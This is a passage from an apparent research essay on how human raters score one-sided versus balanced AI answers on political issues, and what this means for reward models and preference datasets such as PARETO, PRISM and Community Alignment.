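If a developer fitted a reward model to pooled ratings with these same averages, it would learn to score a one-sided answer above the balanced one only when more than about 78 per cent of raters shared that answer's side. Suppose a share p of the raters is on the conservative side. The conservative answer's average is 0.74p + 0.48(1 − p), and the balanced answer's is 0.68p + 0.69(1 − p). The two are equal when 0.06p = 0.21(1 − p), which gives p = 0.78. The liberal answer has the same threshold. This calculation isn't in the paper either. If ratings followed the straight-line rule, the balanced answer were neutral and the two sides were equally committed, a bare majority would be enough.

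Few of these issues divide the American public 78 to 22, but a pool of raters could easily be split that unevenly. Stray and colleagues filled their quotas of liberals and moderates within a few days, then raised the payment from $2.25 to $3.00 to recruit enough conservatives. A developer who doesn't ask raters about their politics wouldn't know that the pool was unbalanced.

The threshold also varies by issue. On abortion, a 26 per cent loss from a starting score of around 0.75 is about 0.20. If supporters of legal abortion disliked an anti-abortion answer only as much as the average group dislikes an answer for the other side, that answer would outscore the balanced one once about half the raters favoured it. They may well dislike it more, which would raise the share needed.

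Comparisons could give a quite different threshold from ratings, and that threshold can't be worked out from PARETO. An average gap of 0.06 could mean that nearly everyone slightly prefers an answer on their own side, or that 60 per cent prefer it and 40 per cent prefer balance. Suppose raters choose between a one-sided answer and a balanced one. If everyone on the answer's side chooses it and all opponents choose balance, the one-sided answer wins once its side has a majority. If only 60 per cent of its side and 10 per cent of opponents choose it, its side must make up more than 80 per cent of the pool. Most developers train on comparisons, so they would need to know what share of each side prefers each answer.

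### Several rules fit the same numbers

PARETO's designed answers take only three positions: against, balanced and for. A curve with a peak fits any three scores, and so does a straight line with a bonus for the middle answer. Milder one-sided answers could show which shape is right, but PARETO has none, because GPT wrote all the one-sided answers to a single declarative standard.

A bonus for balance is quite plausible. Unlike the mild case for licensing, the balanced answer consists of two firm cases, one after the other. Raters might value it because it is informative or courteous, or because an assistant, in their view, has no business taking sides. They might also attend mostly to the paragraph they agree with. A directional rater who gave their own side's paragraph 78 per cent of the weight and the other paragraph 22 per cent would produce the observed scores. (It is the same 78 as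 before because it comes from the same two gaps, 0.06 and 0.21.)

Directional theory could also explain this result through its region of acceptability. If raters think an answer that states contested arguments as facts is unreasonable, and take off 0.075 whichever side it favors, the balanced answer will again score 0.075 above the midpoint. The rating scale could also compress the highest ratings, since a rater who has marked "agree" for a balanced answer has only one step left for an answer they like better.

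Testing a fourth kind of answer would help a lot in choosing among the three explanations in the table. All three reproduce the liberal side's actual scores of 0.48, 0.69 and 0.75, but they predict different scores for a liberal answer that is half as firm as the one GPT wrote and has no paragraph for the other side.

| Explanation | Liberal side's predicted approval of a mild liberal answer |
|---|---|
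| Direction, plus a bonus for showing both sides | 0.68 |
| Squared distance | 0.74 |
| Direction, plus a penalty for unreasonably firm answers | 0.76 |

The first prediction differs from the other two by at least 0.06, which is as large as the average penalty for balance. A study of PARETO's size could detect that difference. The second and third predictions are too close to tell apart this way, so researchers would also have to ask how strongly raters hold their views. Only the distance rule predicts that raters with milder views will prefer milder answers.

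GPT's default answers are an uncertain stand-in for the mild answer because nobody measured how firm they were. They lean liberal overall and scored 0.72 with the liberal side, closer to the squared-distance prediction than to the prediction from direction plus a bonus. But default answers often discuss both sides, so part of that score could come from the bonus.

If squared distance explains the scores, raters' ideal points are still far from zero. For both groups, the curve through the three scores peaks at about 0.9 times the strength of GPT's one-sided answers, so the average partisan would want an answer nearly as strong as one written specifically to argue their side. Averaging the two sides would still produce a moderate reward model.

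### What raters said they liked and disliked

After each answer, raters explained what they had liked or disliked. Stray and colleagues took the comments from people whose seven ratings averaged at least 0.75 or at most 0.25, and used GPT-5 and their own judgment to list common reasons. They then had a smaller GPT model mark which of these reasons each comment mentioned. They gave it only the comments, so it couldn't attribute to raters things they hadn't noticed.

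| Reason for liking the answer | One-sided answers | Default answers | Balanced answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced presentation | 14% | 29% | 66% |
| Impartial even when it disagrees with the rater | 16% | 19% | 40% |
| Agrees with the rater | 36% | 24% | 10% |
| Takes a reasoned stance | 26% | 20% | 9% |

Two-thirds of the people who strongly liked a balanced answer mentioned its balance. This is the study's best evidence that raters like balance for its own sake, but they could have been giving a respectable reason for a score that had other causes.

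Some raters preferred answers that took a side. One praised Grok's answer on gun control because it "immediately stated it's answer without trying to sugar-coat it". Another objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers, writing "There are not two sides of this coin". Such complaints of false balance were rare. Only 4 per cent of balanced answers got a very low score, compared with 14 per cent of one-sided answers and 7 per cent of default answers. Only a tenth of the comments on those low-scoring balanced answers complained of false balance, or roughly 15 comments from some 3,700 readings of balanced answers.

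A more common complaint, made in 45 per cent of comments on the balanced answers that raters disliked, was that the answers were one-sided. Stray and colleagues had expected something like this from research on the "hostile media effect", the tendency of people with strong views to see even-handed coverage as biased against them. A rater who sees a slant in the balanced answer doesn't place it at the neutral point. Raters also called balanced answers confusing or vague more often than they did the other kinds. Fitting two arguments into 150 words probably made the writing worse, so the balanced answers may have earned their scores despite being slightly lower in quality.

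### Do both parties like neutral answers best?

A year before PARETO, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall ran a study with an apparently different result. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* reports that they collected answers from 24 models to questions on 30 political topics and obtained 180,126 assessments from 10,007 Americans. Raters saw pairs of answers without the models' names. In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, Grimmer says raters were asked which answer was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and in which direction.

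Raters saw most of the models as leaning left. OpenAI's o3 had an average slant of −0.17, where negative numbers favour Democrats, and raters saw a Democratic slant on 27 of the 30 topics. One version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, and raters saw no slant on 21 topics. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats still saw one in models from seven of the eight companies.

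Hall writes in Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* that Democrats and Republicans "both liked neutral responses the most". If so, partisans in this study preferred neutral answers to ones on their own side, while partisans in PARETO had the opposite preference.

Hall gives the basis for the statement in an earlier Free Systems essay, *AI's Political Architecture*. It compares the average quality ratings that Democrats, Republicans and independents gave to answers that raters perceived as slanted towards Republicans, slanted towards Democrats, or unslanted. Republicans rated Republican-slanted answers higher than the others did, and Democrats did the same for Democratic-slanted ones. All three groups rated unslanted answers much higher than slanted ones. The statement is therefore accurate about answers that raters *perceived* as neutral. The researchers did not compare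 answers written to be neutral with answers written to take a side, whereas Stray and colleagues did.

The distinction matters because people are less likely to notice a slant they share. In an invented example, a rater reads 100 answers that argue for their own side and 100 balanced ones. They see no slant in half of the answers on their own side and give those an average of 0.86. They call the other half slanted and give them an average of 0.62. They call all the balanced answers unslanted and give them an average of 0.68. The answers they call unslanted then average (50 × 0.86 + 100 × 0.68)/150 = 0.74, above the 0.62 for those they call slanted. But the answers on their own side also average 0.74, above the 0.68 for balanced ones, so both published results can come from one set of ratings. PARETO's fairness ratings make this mechanism believable, since people there found arguments for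 their own side about as fair as balanced answers.

Hall also grouped raters by party, while Stray and colleagues grouped them by their position on the issue in question. A Republican who wants to abolish the death penalty may dislike a Republican-slanted answer about it, so grouping by party may understate how much people prefer answers from their own side of the issue. Raters who have to look for bias in each pair of answers may also score an answer lower when they find it.

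Hall also suggests that people want neutrality when they reflect but enjoy agreement in the moment. That could well explain why users like chatbots that share their politics. It doesn't explain why the results of these two studies differ, because both asked for a considered judgment in a survey.

In a cleaner test, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall instructed the models to be neutral. Raters found the resulting answers less biased and of higher quality, as Harrison reports, and were more willing to trust and use the models. According to Polarization Research Lab, the improvement in perceived bias was strongest among Republicans. In PARETO, moving from GPT's default answer to its balanced one likewise raises approval from 0.60 to 0.68 on the conservative side and lowers it from 0.72 to 0.69 on the liberal side, so the average goes up. When the default answer leans left, a more neutral one can please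 people more on average, even if partisans would like an answer on their own side still more.

Both scoring rules predict that gain for Republicans, since a left-leaning answer is both on the opposite side from them and far from their position. Democrats would be more informative because the rules can predict different ratings for them. Democrats who score by direction should rate the neutral version lower, while those close to the centre who score by proximity should rate it higher. Even that result would need careful interpretation, because the instruction also changed the style of the answers, which used words such as "balance" and "complex" more often.

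The three researchers told Fox Business that a user's like or dislike of an answer doesn't show whether the reaction had to do with slant. The same is true of preference data. Asking about slant separately, as the researchers did, gives a developer a measure of the slant readers perceive in an answer.

### Whether raters find their own view in an answer

A rater may also judge a balanced answer by whether it includes their own view. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured this directly in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. Each of 1,208 Americans wrote a short statement of their view on each of three questions from a pool of 60, and read eight models' answers to each question. They rated how well each answer represented their perspective, from 1 to 5. They also voted on one another's statements, and the researchers used the votes to group people who shared a viewpoint.

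An answer covers a viewpoint if the people who hold that viewpoint give the answer an average rating of at least 4. A model's score is the share of viewpoints it covers, averaged over questions. On gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints. An answer that covered only the view that laws should be stricter, held by 61 per cent, and a mixed position, held by 5 per cent, would score 2/6, or 0.33. If each viewpoint is weighted by its number of supporters, the score rises to 0.66.

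The models averaged 0.39 on the unweighted score. Choosing the best of the eight answers for each viewpoint would raise this only to 0.69. On the weighted measure, most models scored lower than a hypothetical model that covered only the largest viewpoint on every question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings within large groups may be noisier, because people who hold the same view don't always agree on whether an answer represents it. Such disagreement would make it harder to predict a rater's score from their position alone.

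A rater at +1 may feel fully represented by an answer that gives their view one paragraph among five, even if the answer's overall stance is far from their own. The score then depends on whichever view in the answer is closest to the rater's, so it follows neither of the two scoring rules. Stray and colleagues object that such a measure can only go up as an answer adds perspectives, even though each addition makes the answer longer and may annoy people who hold other views.

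Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared their scores with the perceived slant that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had measured, for the seven models and 15 questions the two studies had in common. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to look more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. OpenAI's o4-mini covered the most viewpoints on these questions and ranked as the second most slanted. This pattern makes sense, because an answer can look neutral when it is bland and leaves most views out. But with only seven models, a correlation at least this strong would turn up by chance more than a third of the time. PARETO's balanced answers also show that an answer can include both sides without losing the approval of either.

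Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether an AI judge, now a common source of preference judgments, could predict these human ratings. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written view and that person's ratings of other answers to the same question. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.70 for averaging the person's other ratings. The judge did much better at ranking models, and its ranking correlated at 0.88 with the human one. It is therefore more useful to a developer who wants average ratings than to one who wants to know who disagrees.

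Unlike PARETO's raters, each person in this study rated eight answers to the same question, which permits comparisons within one person, and described their own view in words instead of choosing one of two sides. If independent readers placed the views and the answers on a common scale, researchers could check whether a rater's scores rise as answers take the rater's side more firmly or fall as answers get further from the rater's view. The scores would still measure how well an answer represents the rater, not whether the rater approves of it. Also, all the answers were models' ordinary responses, so few may take a rater's side more firmly than the rater does.

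## How the question, the scale and the instructions change the score

Raters tick a box or move a slider without reporting the rule behind their score, so a developer has to infer what the raters wanted. Some rating formats don't record the information needed to do this, and others may lead raters to use a rule they wouldn't otherwise have used.

### Five ways to collect a judgment

The rater is again at +1, and the balanced, mild and firm answers on licensing are at 0, +1 and +3. The table uses the two formulas to show what this rater might do in each format. The marks out of 5 and out of 100 are illustrative, since people convert liking into numbers differently.

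| Format | Directional rater | Proximity rater | Could the data separate the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between mild and firm | Firm | Mild | Yes, with this pair |
| Choice with strength | Firm is better | Mild is better | Yes, and with some other pairs too |
| Agreement with "I approve of this answer", 1 to 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 4, 5, 3 | Yes, unless the mild answer already gets full marks |
| Slider, 0 to 100 | 50, 60, 80 | 90, 100, 60 | Yes, if the rater leaves room at the top |
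| Placing each answer on a left–right scale | 0, +1, +3 | 0, +1, +3 | No |

Asking how strongly raters prefer an answer helps distinguish the two rules when their choices alone can't. A rater at +3 prefers the firmer of any two answers between 0 and +3 under both rules. But if this rater compares 0 with +1, then +1 with +2, then +2 with +3, the three gaps are 6, 6 and 6 under directional scoring and 5, 3 and 1 under proximity scoring. A proximity rater would go from "much better" to "slightly better", while a directional rater would give the same reply each time. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a directional rater whose enthusiasm tapers off as answers get firmer would show the same decline.

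Agreement scales have few steps, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a five-point scale can miss on ordinary prompts. Annotators rated two answers separately for helpfulness and other qualities, then chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The ratings and preferences mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90. But in 45.5 per cent of pairs with the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one answer.

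A 100-point slider gives raters more scores to choose from, but they may use different parts of the scale. Raters can differ widely even on a five-point scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were a 1 or a 5 ranged from 10 to 81 per cent. Annotators agreed somewhat more when they compared items than when they rated them singly. Each annotator's ranking correlated with the group's at between 0.78 and 0.92 for comparisons, against 0.71 to 0.87 for single ratings.

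When a rater gives almost nothing but 1s and 5s, the rules are hard to tell apart, because a directional rater would give both the mild and firm answers a 5. Such raters aren't necessarily careless. In a survey for the dissertation *Explorations of Heterogeneity in Models of Voter Choice*, Jenke (2018) found that people who saw an issue in moral terms liked candidates much less once their positions differed even slightly, and that further differences mattered less. Other people's liking fell at a roughly constant rate as the distance grew. A rater who opposes licensing on moral grounds might therefore dislike the mild and firm answers about equally, which neither squared distance nor the directional product predicts.

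The format of a question can even reverse one person's ranking. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 1971 in which people chose A over B when asked to pick one, but gave B the higher number when asked to put a number on each.

### Missing ties and discarded disagreements

Wang and colleagues gave annotators no way to call two acceptable answers equal, because they wanted to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* offers some support for that concern, since its annotators who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. On a contested issue, though, a tie can help show how a rater scores, because a rater at the neutral point is indifferent between mild and firm answers only under directional scoring. Without a tie option, an indifferent rater has to guess, and the guesses look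 like noise.

Cleaning the data can distort the results more. Wang and colleagues used judgments on a scale from −3 to +3 with no zero. For each pair, they kept the three most similar judgments, then dropped the pair if those three spread over more than two points or if their average rounded to zero. These steps raised the agreement statistic from 0.49 to 0.88.

Suppose three raters, drawn from a pool that splits 60 to 40, compare a firm answer on licensing with a balanced one. The procedure discards every mixed verdict, because two votes of −1 and one of +1 average out near zero, and stronger scores make the spread too wide. Only the unanimous pairs remain, which are 0.6³ + 0.4³, or 28 per cent, of the total, and 77 per cent of those favour the majority's choice. This triples the Bradley-Terry reward gap, from 0.41 to 1.22. Some of the real pairs had four or five judgments, so more of those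 would remain. The procedure makes sense when annotators disagree because somebody misread an answer, but here it would turn a modest majority into a large one before training starts.

### Scales that suggest a rule

The scale people use to mark their own position may affect their later choices. Jenke randomly gave Americans one of two scales for the minimum wage, both running from no minimum to $16 an hour. One group chose among nine policies at $2 intervals. The other picked one end of the scale and then said how intensely they favoured it. Everyone then chose between two candidates on their side, one a single step away from their own position and the other at the end of the scale.

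Jenke's analysis covers 508 people and excludes those at the middle or the ends of the scale. Directional scoring predicts that people will choose the extreme candidate. Of those who saw the list of policies, 23 per cent did, compared with 40 per cent of those who saw the intensity scale. Jenke found the same pattern in a separate online sample, and political knowledge made no detectable difference to it. In a nationally representative survey, Kropko and Banda similarly found that directional voting was more likely when people understood the scale as degrees of intensity, and proximity voting when they understood it as a range of policies.

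Jenke's experiment changed the candidates as well as the scale, so its results don't show that the scale alone switched people from one rule to the other. A respondent who wanted $12 chose between candidates who wanted $14 and $16. A respondent who wanted $16 "somewhat intensely" chose between two candidates who both wanted $16, one quite intensely and one very intensely. That respondent could pick the more intense candidate without giving up anything on policy, which may explain some of the 16-point difference. Even with the intensity scale, 60 per cent preferred the less intense candidate.

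AI answers may be closer to the intensity condition, because the mild and firm answers both support licensing and differ mainly in how strongly. If Jenke's result carries over to text, the voter experiments that used ranges of policies understate how often raters would score by direction. This inference would be weaker for answers that recommended different laws, such as a licence for handguns only and a licence for every firearm.

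The numbering of a scale might matter too. Jenke suggests that a midpoint of 5 encourages people to think about distance, while a midpoint of 0 emphasizes that there are two sides. Tomz and Van Houweling used a scale from −5 to +5, so if Jenke is right, the numbering should have helped the directional rule in their experiment, but the rule still did poorly.

### Teaching raters a rule

A developer could also choose a rule and train raters to follow it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tried this with a simple game in which a delivery vehicle gains and loses points along a path. Raters following one rule, partial return, prefer the path that collects more points. Raters following another, regret, prefer the path whose decisions are closer to the best available. For example, a winning lottery ticket is better than a losing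 one by partial return, but buying either is a mistake by regret.

Training people to calculate and apply a rule moved their choices towards it. Rewording the question had a smaller effect. When people were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", their choices fitted the partial return rule better than when they were asked which path they preferred. The question written to encourage the regret rule made no clear difference. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to encourage a third rule moved choices towards the regret rule instead. Each of these training and wording conditions had only nine or ten people.

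Getting people to follow a rule more closely didn't always produce a better reward model. After training in partial return, people's choices fitted that rule better, but the rewards learned from those choices led to worse play than the rewards learned from the control group's choices.

On licensing, the equivalent might be to ask raters "Which answer is closest to the position you want?" or "Which answer does more for your side?" Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't test written answers, so we can only guess whether either question would work. If one did, the developer would get a more predictable reward model, but the data couldn't show which rule raters follow when the question doesn't steer them.

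### Where raters think an answer stands

Both rules need someone to assign a number to the answer's stance. Early builders of attitude scales hoped it wouldn't matter who did this, and *The Influence of Individual Opinion on Construction of An Attitude Scale* sets out the premise that a statement's place on the scale must not depend on the attitudes of the people who sort the statements. Carl Hovland and Muzafer Sherif later found that it did. As LaFave and Sherif report in *Reference scale and placement of items with the own categories procedure*, people with widely different views on the social position of Black Americans judged some statements differently, particularly the supposedly neutral ones.

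*The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) is the best-known demonstration with longer material. The researchers showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American network news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut. The students rated the coverage's treatment of Israel on a scale from 1 (strongly biased against) to 9 (strongly biased in favour), with 5 as fair. Pro-Israeli students gave it an average of 2.9, and pro-Arab students gave it 6.7.

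Students with mixed or neutral feelings rated the coverage 3.8, so they also thought it leaned against Israel. Their rating was 0.9 points from the pro-Israeli group's and 2.9 from the pro-Arab group's. People often describe this result as partisans finding hostility in neutral coverage, but that is a little too simple.

Vallone and colleagues propose two mechanisms. Partisans may agree on what a programme contained but disagree on what fair coverage would have contained, or they may perceive or remember different content. The second mechanism seems to have played a part, since pro-Israeli students thought 16 per cent of the references to Israel were favourable and 57 per cent unfavourable, while pro-Arab students thought 42 per cent were favourable and 26 per cent unfavourable.

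Raters who interpret an answer's content differently will disagree about what stance it takes, and this matters under both scoring rules. Raters may also have different ideas of fairness and so place the neutral point differently, but that matters only under directional scoring.

The effect depends on strong feelings. In a telephone survey before the 1980 presidential election, two-thirds of 160 voters thought the media had been fair, though 89 per cent of those who saw a bias thought it was against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers had Carter and Reagan supporters, few of whom still cared much, rate particular articles, and found no general tendency to see hostility. Researchers have since documented the effect many times with news, and complaints that PARETO's balanced answers were one-sided suggest something similar with AI text. The effect will probably be stronger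 on abortion than on a question that raters care little about.

Displacement can make a proximity rater look directional. Suppose a rater at +1 reads the balanced answer as slightly hostile, at −0.5, and the firm answer on their own side as quite reasonable, at +2. The rater then picks the firm answer, which is 1 away, over the balanced one, which is 1.5 away. On the developer's scale, the firm answer is 2 away and the balanced one is 1 away, so the same choice looks directional.

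It could also have hidden some of the raters' preference for balance in PARETO. If raters saw a hostile slant in the balanced answers but read the one-sided ones accurately, a directional rule would score the balanced answers below the midpoint of the two one-sided scores. They scored above it, so the true bonus for balance may be larger than the 0.075 in the averages.

Using each rater's own placements would fix the misreading but bring back projection. Asking raters to compare answers with each other may be a safer way to place them. *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes* notes that people's attitudes can change how they group items into categories even when the order of the items stays the same. Supporters and opponents of licensing might agree on which of two answers is more favourable but disagree about which answer is neutral.

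Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, had people compare 100 arguments from the BBC debate programme *Question Time* in pairs. For each of 934 pairs, three people said which argument was more left-wing and three said which was more right-wing. The rankings from the two questions matched closely, with an agreement statistic of 0.889, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Pooling many uncertain judgments produced this reliable ranking even though individuals often disagreed. All three gave the same reply on only 28 per cent of pairs for the left-wing question and 22 per cent for the right-wing one.

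Robinson and colleagues contrast the 0.889 with a figure of 0.305 for arguments judged one at a time, and conclude that people struggle to place arguments on an absolute scale. Their data can't support that conclusion, because people in the single-item task said whether an argument was political at all, and only language models placed arguments on a left–right scale. Also, 0.305 measures agreement between individuals, while 0.889 measures agreement between two pooled rankings.

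The models' placements were fairly good, and combining several models gave rankings that agreed with the human ranking at about 0.80. A developer could use them for a first sort.

However, comparisons of this kind measure only the gaps between items, so they can't locate the neutral point that directional scoring needs. Researchers would have to ask raters separately whether an answer favours either side, and that is the judgment partisans are most likely to disagree about.

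### Whose judgment raters think they are giving

Raters also have to decide whose ideal point to apply. Coyne distinguishes three roles for them. As an extension of the designers, raters judge as the designers would. As evidence, they tell the designers something, such as a fact or what the public thinks. As an authority, they have some right to settle the matter themselves because they represent the public. The table adapts Coyne's sample questions to licensing, with invented ideal points for a rater whose own view is +3.

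| Role | A question that suggests it | Ideal point the rater might use |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which answer best fits company policy? | The company's, say 0 |
| Evidence about the public | Which answer would most people think better? | A guess at the public's view, say +0.5 |
| Authority | Which answer should the assistant give? | Their own, +3 |

If the company wants neutrality, v is zero under the first question, and a directional rater has to score by distance or guess. Telling raters to apply a neutral policy might therefore lead them to score roughly by proximity, whatever rule they would use for their own views. This prediction follows from the formulas and would need testing.

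The instructions that Coyne quotes from the leading laboratories are too general to settle how raters should score the answers in the licensing example. DeepMind did ask raters whether an answer broke specific rules, such as one against offering financial advice. With a similar rule against taking sides, raters would know how to mark the firm answer, but the mild answer would break the rule too, so the data would not show how strongly each answer took a side.

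Raters who all intend to give their own view may still interpret an instruction differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. On licensing, a rater who wants usable arguments could favour the firm answer regardless of which side it took. Asking raters the same question twice wouldn't reveal these different interpretations, because each rater would give the same reply both times.

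The role also determines which quality checks make sense. Coyne thinks that screening raters for agreement with the designers, as OpenAI did, suits extension, and that measuring agreement between raters suits extension or questions of fact. Neither check suits a pool meant to represent the public, because disagreement is part of what the developer wants to learn. Discarding mixed verdicts, as Wang and colleagues did, would be a mistake with such a pool for the same reason.

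### A study that could separate the rules

No AI study described so far varies only an answer's firmness. In its first session, such a study would measure raters' ideal points by asking for their own view on licensing and, separately, the stance they want an assistant to take. Raters would also report separately how much they care, so that a preference for a moderate policy isn't scored the same as a weak preference. Half would see a range of policies and half an intensity scale, which would show whether the scale itself changes later choices.

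The raters would answer the same questions again some weeks later. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave almost random replies when asked the same political question months apart. A rater whose answer moves from +1 to −1 between rounds has no stable ideal point for either rule to use.

The answers would run from −3 to +3 in half steps, with several versions at each strength, so that a low score for one badly written text isn't mistaken for dislike of its stance. All would be about the same length. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) likewise had annotators compare only texts of similar length. A second set of answers would present both sides while leaning one way by varying amounts, to test whether raters like moderate stances or like hearing both sides. Other readers, drawn equally from supporters and opponents, would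 place the answers on the scale and judge the writing.

In the main session, each rater would choose between an answer at their own ideal point and several firmer answers, some milder ones and some from the other side. The answer a rater chooses most often shows where their liking peaks, and the way this peak changes from rater to rater distinguishes the explanations. The table shows the predicted favourite for raters at three ideal points.

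| How raters score | Rater at +0.5 | Rater at +1 | Rater at +1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | +0.5 | +1 | +1.5 |
| Equal mix of the two rules | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Direction, with a limit of +2 on what is reasonable | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Direction | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Wants assistants to stay neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The columns use raters' own views. For the last row, the first session's question about what an assistant should say would explain the result.

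Raters would see some pairs again in a later session, in the opposite order and lightly reworded, to show how often they contradict themselves. Order alone may affect their choices. Wang and colleagues' annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6 per cent of cases and the first in 36.5, though better models may have written more of the second answers. A tie button would let raters record that they have no preference. Researchers could also randomly assign the three questions about whose judgment to apply, and have raters score a few answers on a slider to check whether their ratings and choices agree.

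The basic test wouldn't need many people. Suppose 15 per cent of raters are directional and everyone errs 15 per cent of the time, roughly as Tomz and Van Houweling estimated for voters. Then 25.5 per cent of raters would pick the firmest answer on their side over one that matches their own position, while 15 per cent would pick the wrong answer in pairs where the directional and proximity rules agree. About 230 choices of each kind, each from a different rater, would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 per cent significance level. PARETO recruited more than 7,000 people, so a study of that size could run the test on several issues and compare strong partisans with everyone else.

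## Disagreement and inconsistency in preference datasets

Existing preference datasets show some of the reasons raters disagree, though they can't replace a study like that. Suppose ten raters compare the mild answer on licensing (+1) with the firm one (+3), and six choose the mild one. That split could have any of four explanations.

| Source of disagreement | Who the ten raters might be | If they judge the same pair again |
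|---|---|---|
| Different ideal points | All score by proximity; six are at +1 and four at +3 | Nobody switches |
| Different scoring rules | All are at +1; six score by proximity and four by direction | Nobody switches |
| Different readings of the question | All are at +1 and score by proximity, but four take "better" to mean "more use in an argument" | Nobody switches |
| No stable view | Two always choose the mild answer and eight pick at random | About four switch |

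Asking the same question again would identify raters with no stable view, and rewording it might identify those who read it differently. Differences in ideal point are much harder to distinguish from differences in scoring rule. A proximity rater at +3 and a directional rater at +1 both rank the firm answer first, the mild one second and the balanced one third. They agree about every pair of answers up to +3, because both choose the one more favourable to licensing. They can disagree only when an answer is firmer than +3. The directional rater would like an answer at +5 best, for example, while the proximity rater would prefer the one at +3.

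Researchers therefore can't infer the scoring rule from raters' choices alone. The dataset also has to record each rater's position on the issue and include contested prompts with answers that vary in strength.

### What the datasets record

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains many contested prompts. The researchers recruited 1,500 people, who held 8,011 live conversations with 21 models. Each person was asked to hold two conversations about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial in their community. Abortion and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict were common topics. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the rater scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100.

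Before the conversations, raters reported their demographics and religion and described their values in their own words. The survey had no questions about their politics or their positions on issues. Raters wrote their own prompts, so a researcher could try to infer a rater's position from the prompt, but it would then be hard to separate an answer's stance from its agreement with the user.

Raters also rarely judged the same prompt. One exception is a cluster of 14 people, seven religious and seven not, who asked whether God exists. Whether someone is religious is a fair guide to their view on that question, so a larger set of this kind would be useful.

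PRISM offers weak evidence about how raters score neutral answers. Phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered an answer's score, though less than a refusal did. But Kirk and colleagues found that these and other style features explained only 6 per cent of the variation in scores, and an answer that disclaims opinions is different from one that sets out both sides.

Community Alignment, a larger dataset from Meta, was designed around the problem that a model's answers vary little in the values they express. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models everyday questions and checked which values their answers expressed. On average, a set of four answers sampled from one model included a traditional rather than secular answer only 15 per cent of the time. Asking a model to write four answers "that represent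 diverse values" raised this to 60 per cent.

The researchers then tested how much the range of answers matters. An AI judge relabelled the opening turns of PRISM's conversations, always choosing the answer closer to one value, and they trained models on its choices. With PRISM's original answers, the fine-tuned models beat their starting versions on that value only slightly more often than chance. With answers written to be diverse, they won about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. The judge applied much the same criterion in both cases, so the difference came from the answers. This suggests that even raters who follow a rule for scoring stance perfectly can't teach it to a model if they never see answers that take stances of different strengths.

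The Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts. Raters explained their choice in 44 per cent of the comparisons. The researchers balanced part of the sample by age, gender and ethnicity, but they don't describe any measure of raters' own positions.

The same paper reports a separate survey of 15,000 people, who chose among a balanced answer, an answer from each end of a value dimension, and a model's default answer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues scored balanced answers 0.5 and answers from the two ends 0 and 1, then averaged each person's scores, leaving out choices of the default. Most averages were near 0.5, which could mean that people like balanced answers or that they chose, for example, traditional and secular answers about equally often.

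OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a third dataset, from about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which the ideal behaviour is a matter of judgment, and explained the ranking. OpenAI generated three of the answers to cover different realistic opinions about how best to respond, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Full rankings are more informative than single choices, but these opinions may have little to do with how firmly an answer takes a side. OpenAI published participants' demographics but doesn't mention their positions on issues. Participants agreed about 80 per cent of the time with a model that ranked the answers according to the company's Model Spec. Political content was among the areas where they disagreed with the model most.

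In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100, and recorded their political affiliation and moral values. But participants rated only prompts, so the data doesn't show how they would score an answer's stance.

| Dataset | What raters judged | Contested prompts? | Raters' own positions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Up to four answers, on a slider | Yes | No |
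| Community Alignment | Best of four answers | Not specifically | None described |
| Collective alignment | Ranking of four answers | Yes | None described |
| PluriHarms | Harmfulness of a prompt | Some | Political affiliation, but not issue by issue |
| PARETO | One answer per issue, on seven statements | Yes | Side only, not strength |

None of these datasets is enough to recover the scoring rule. PARETO comes closest, but it doesn't record how strongly each rater holds their view, and it includes no answers of intermediate strength.

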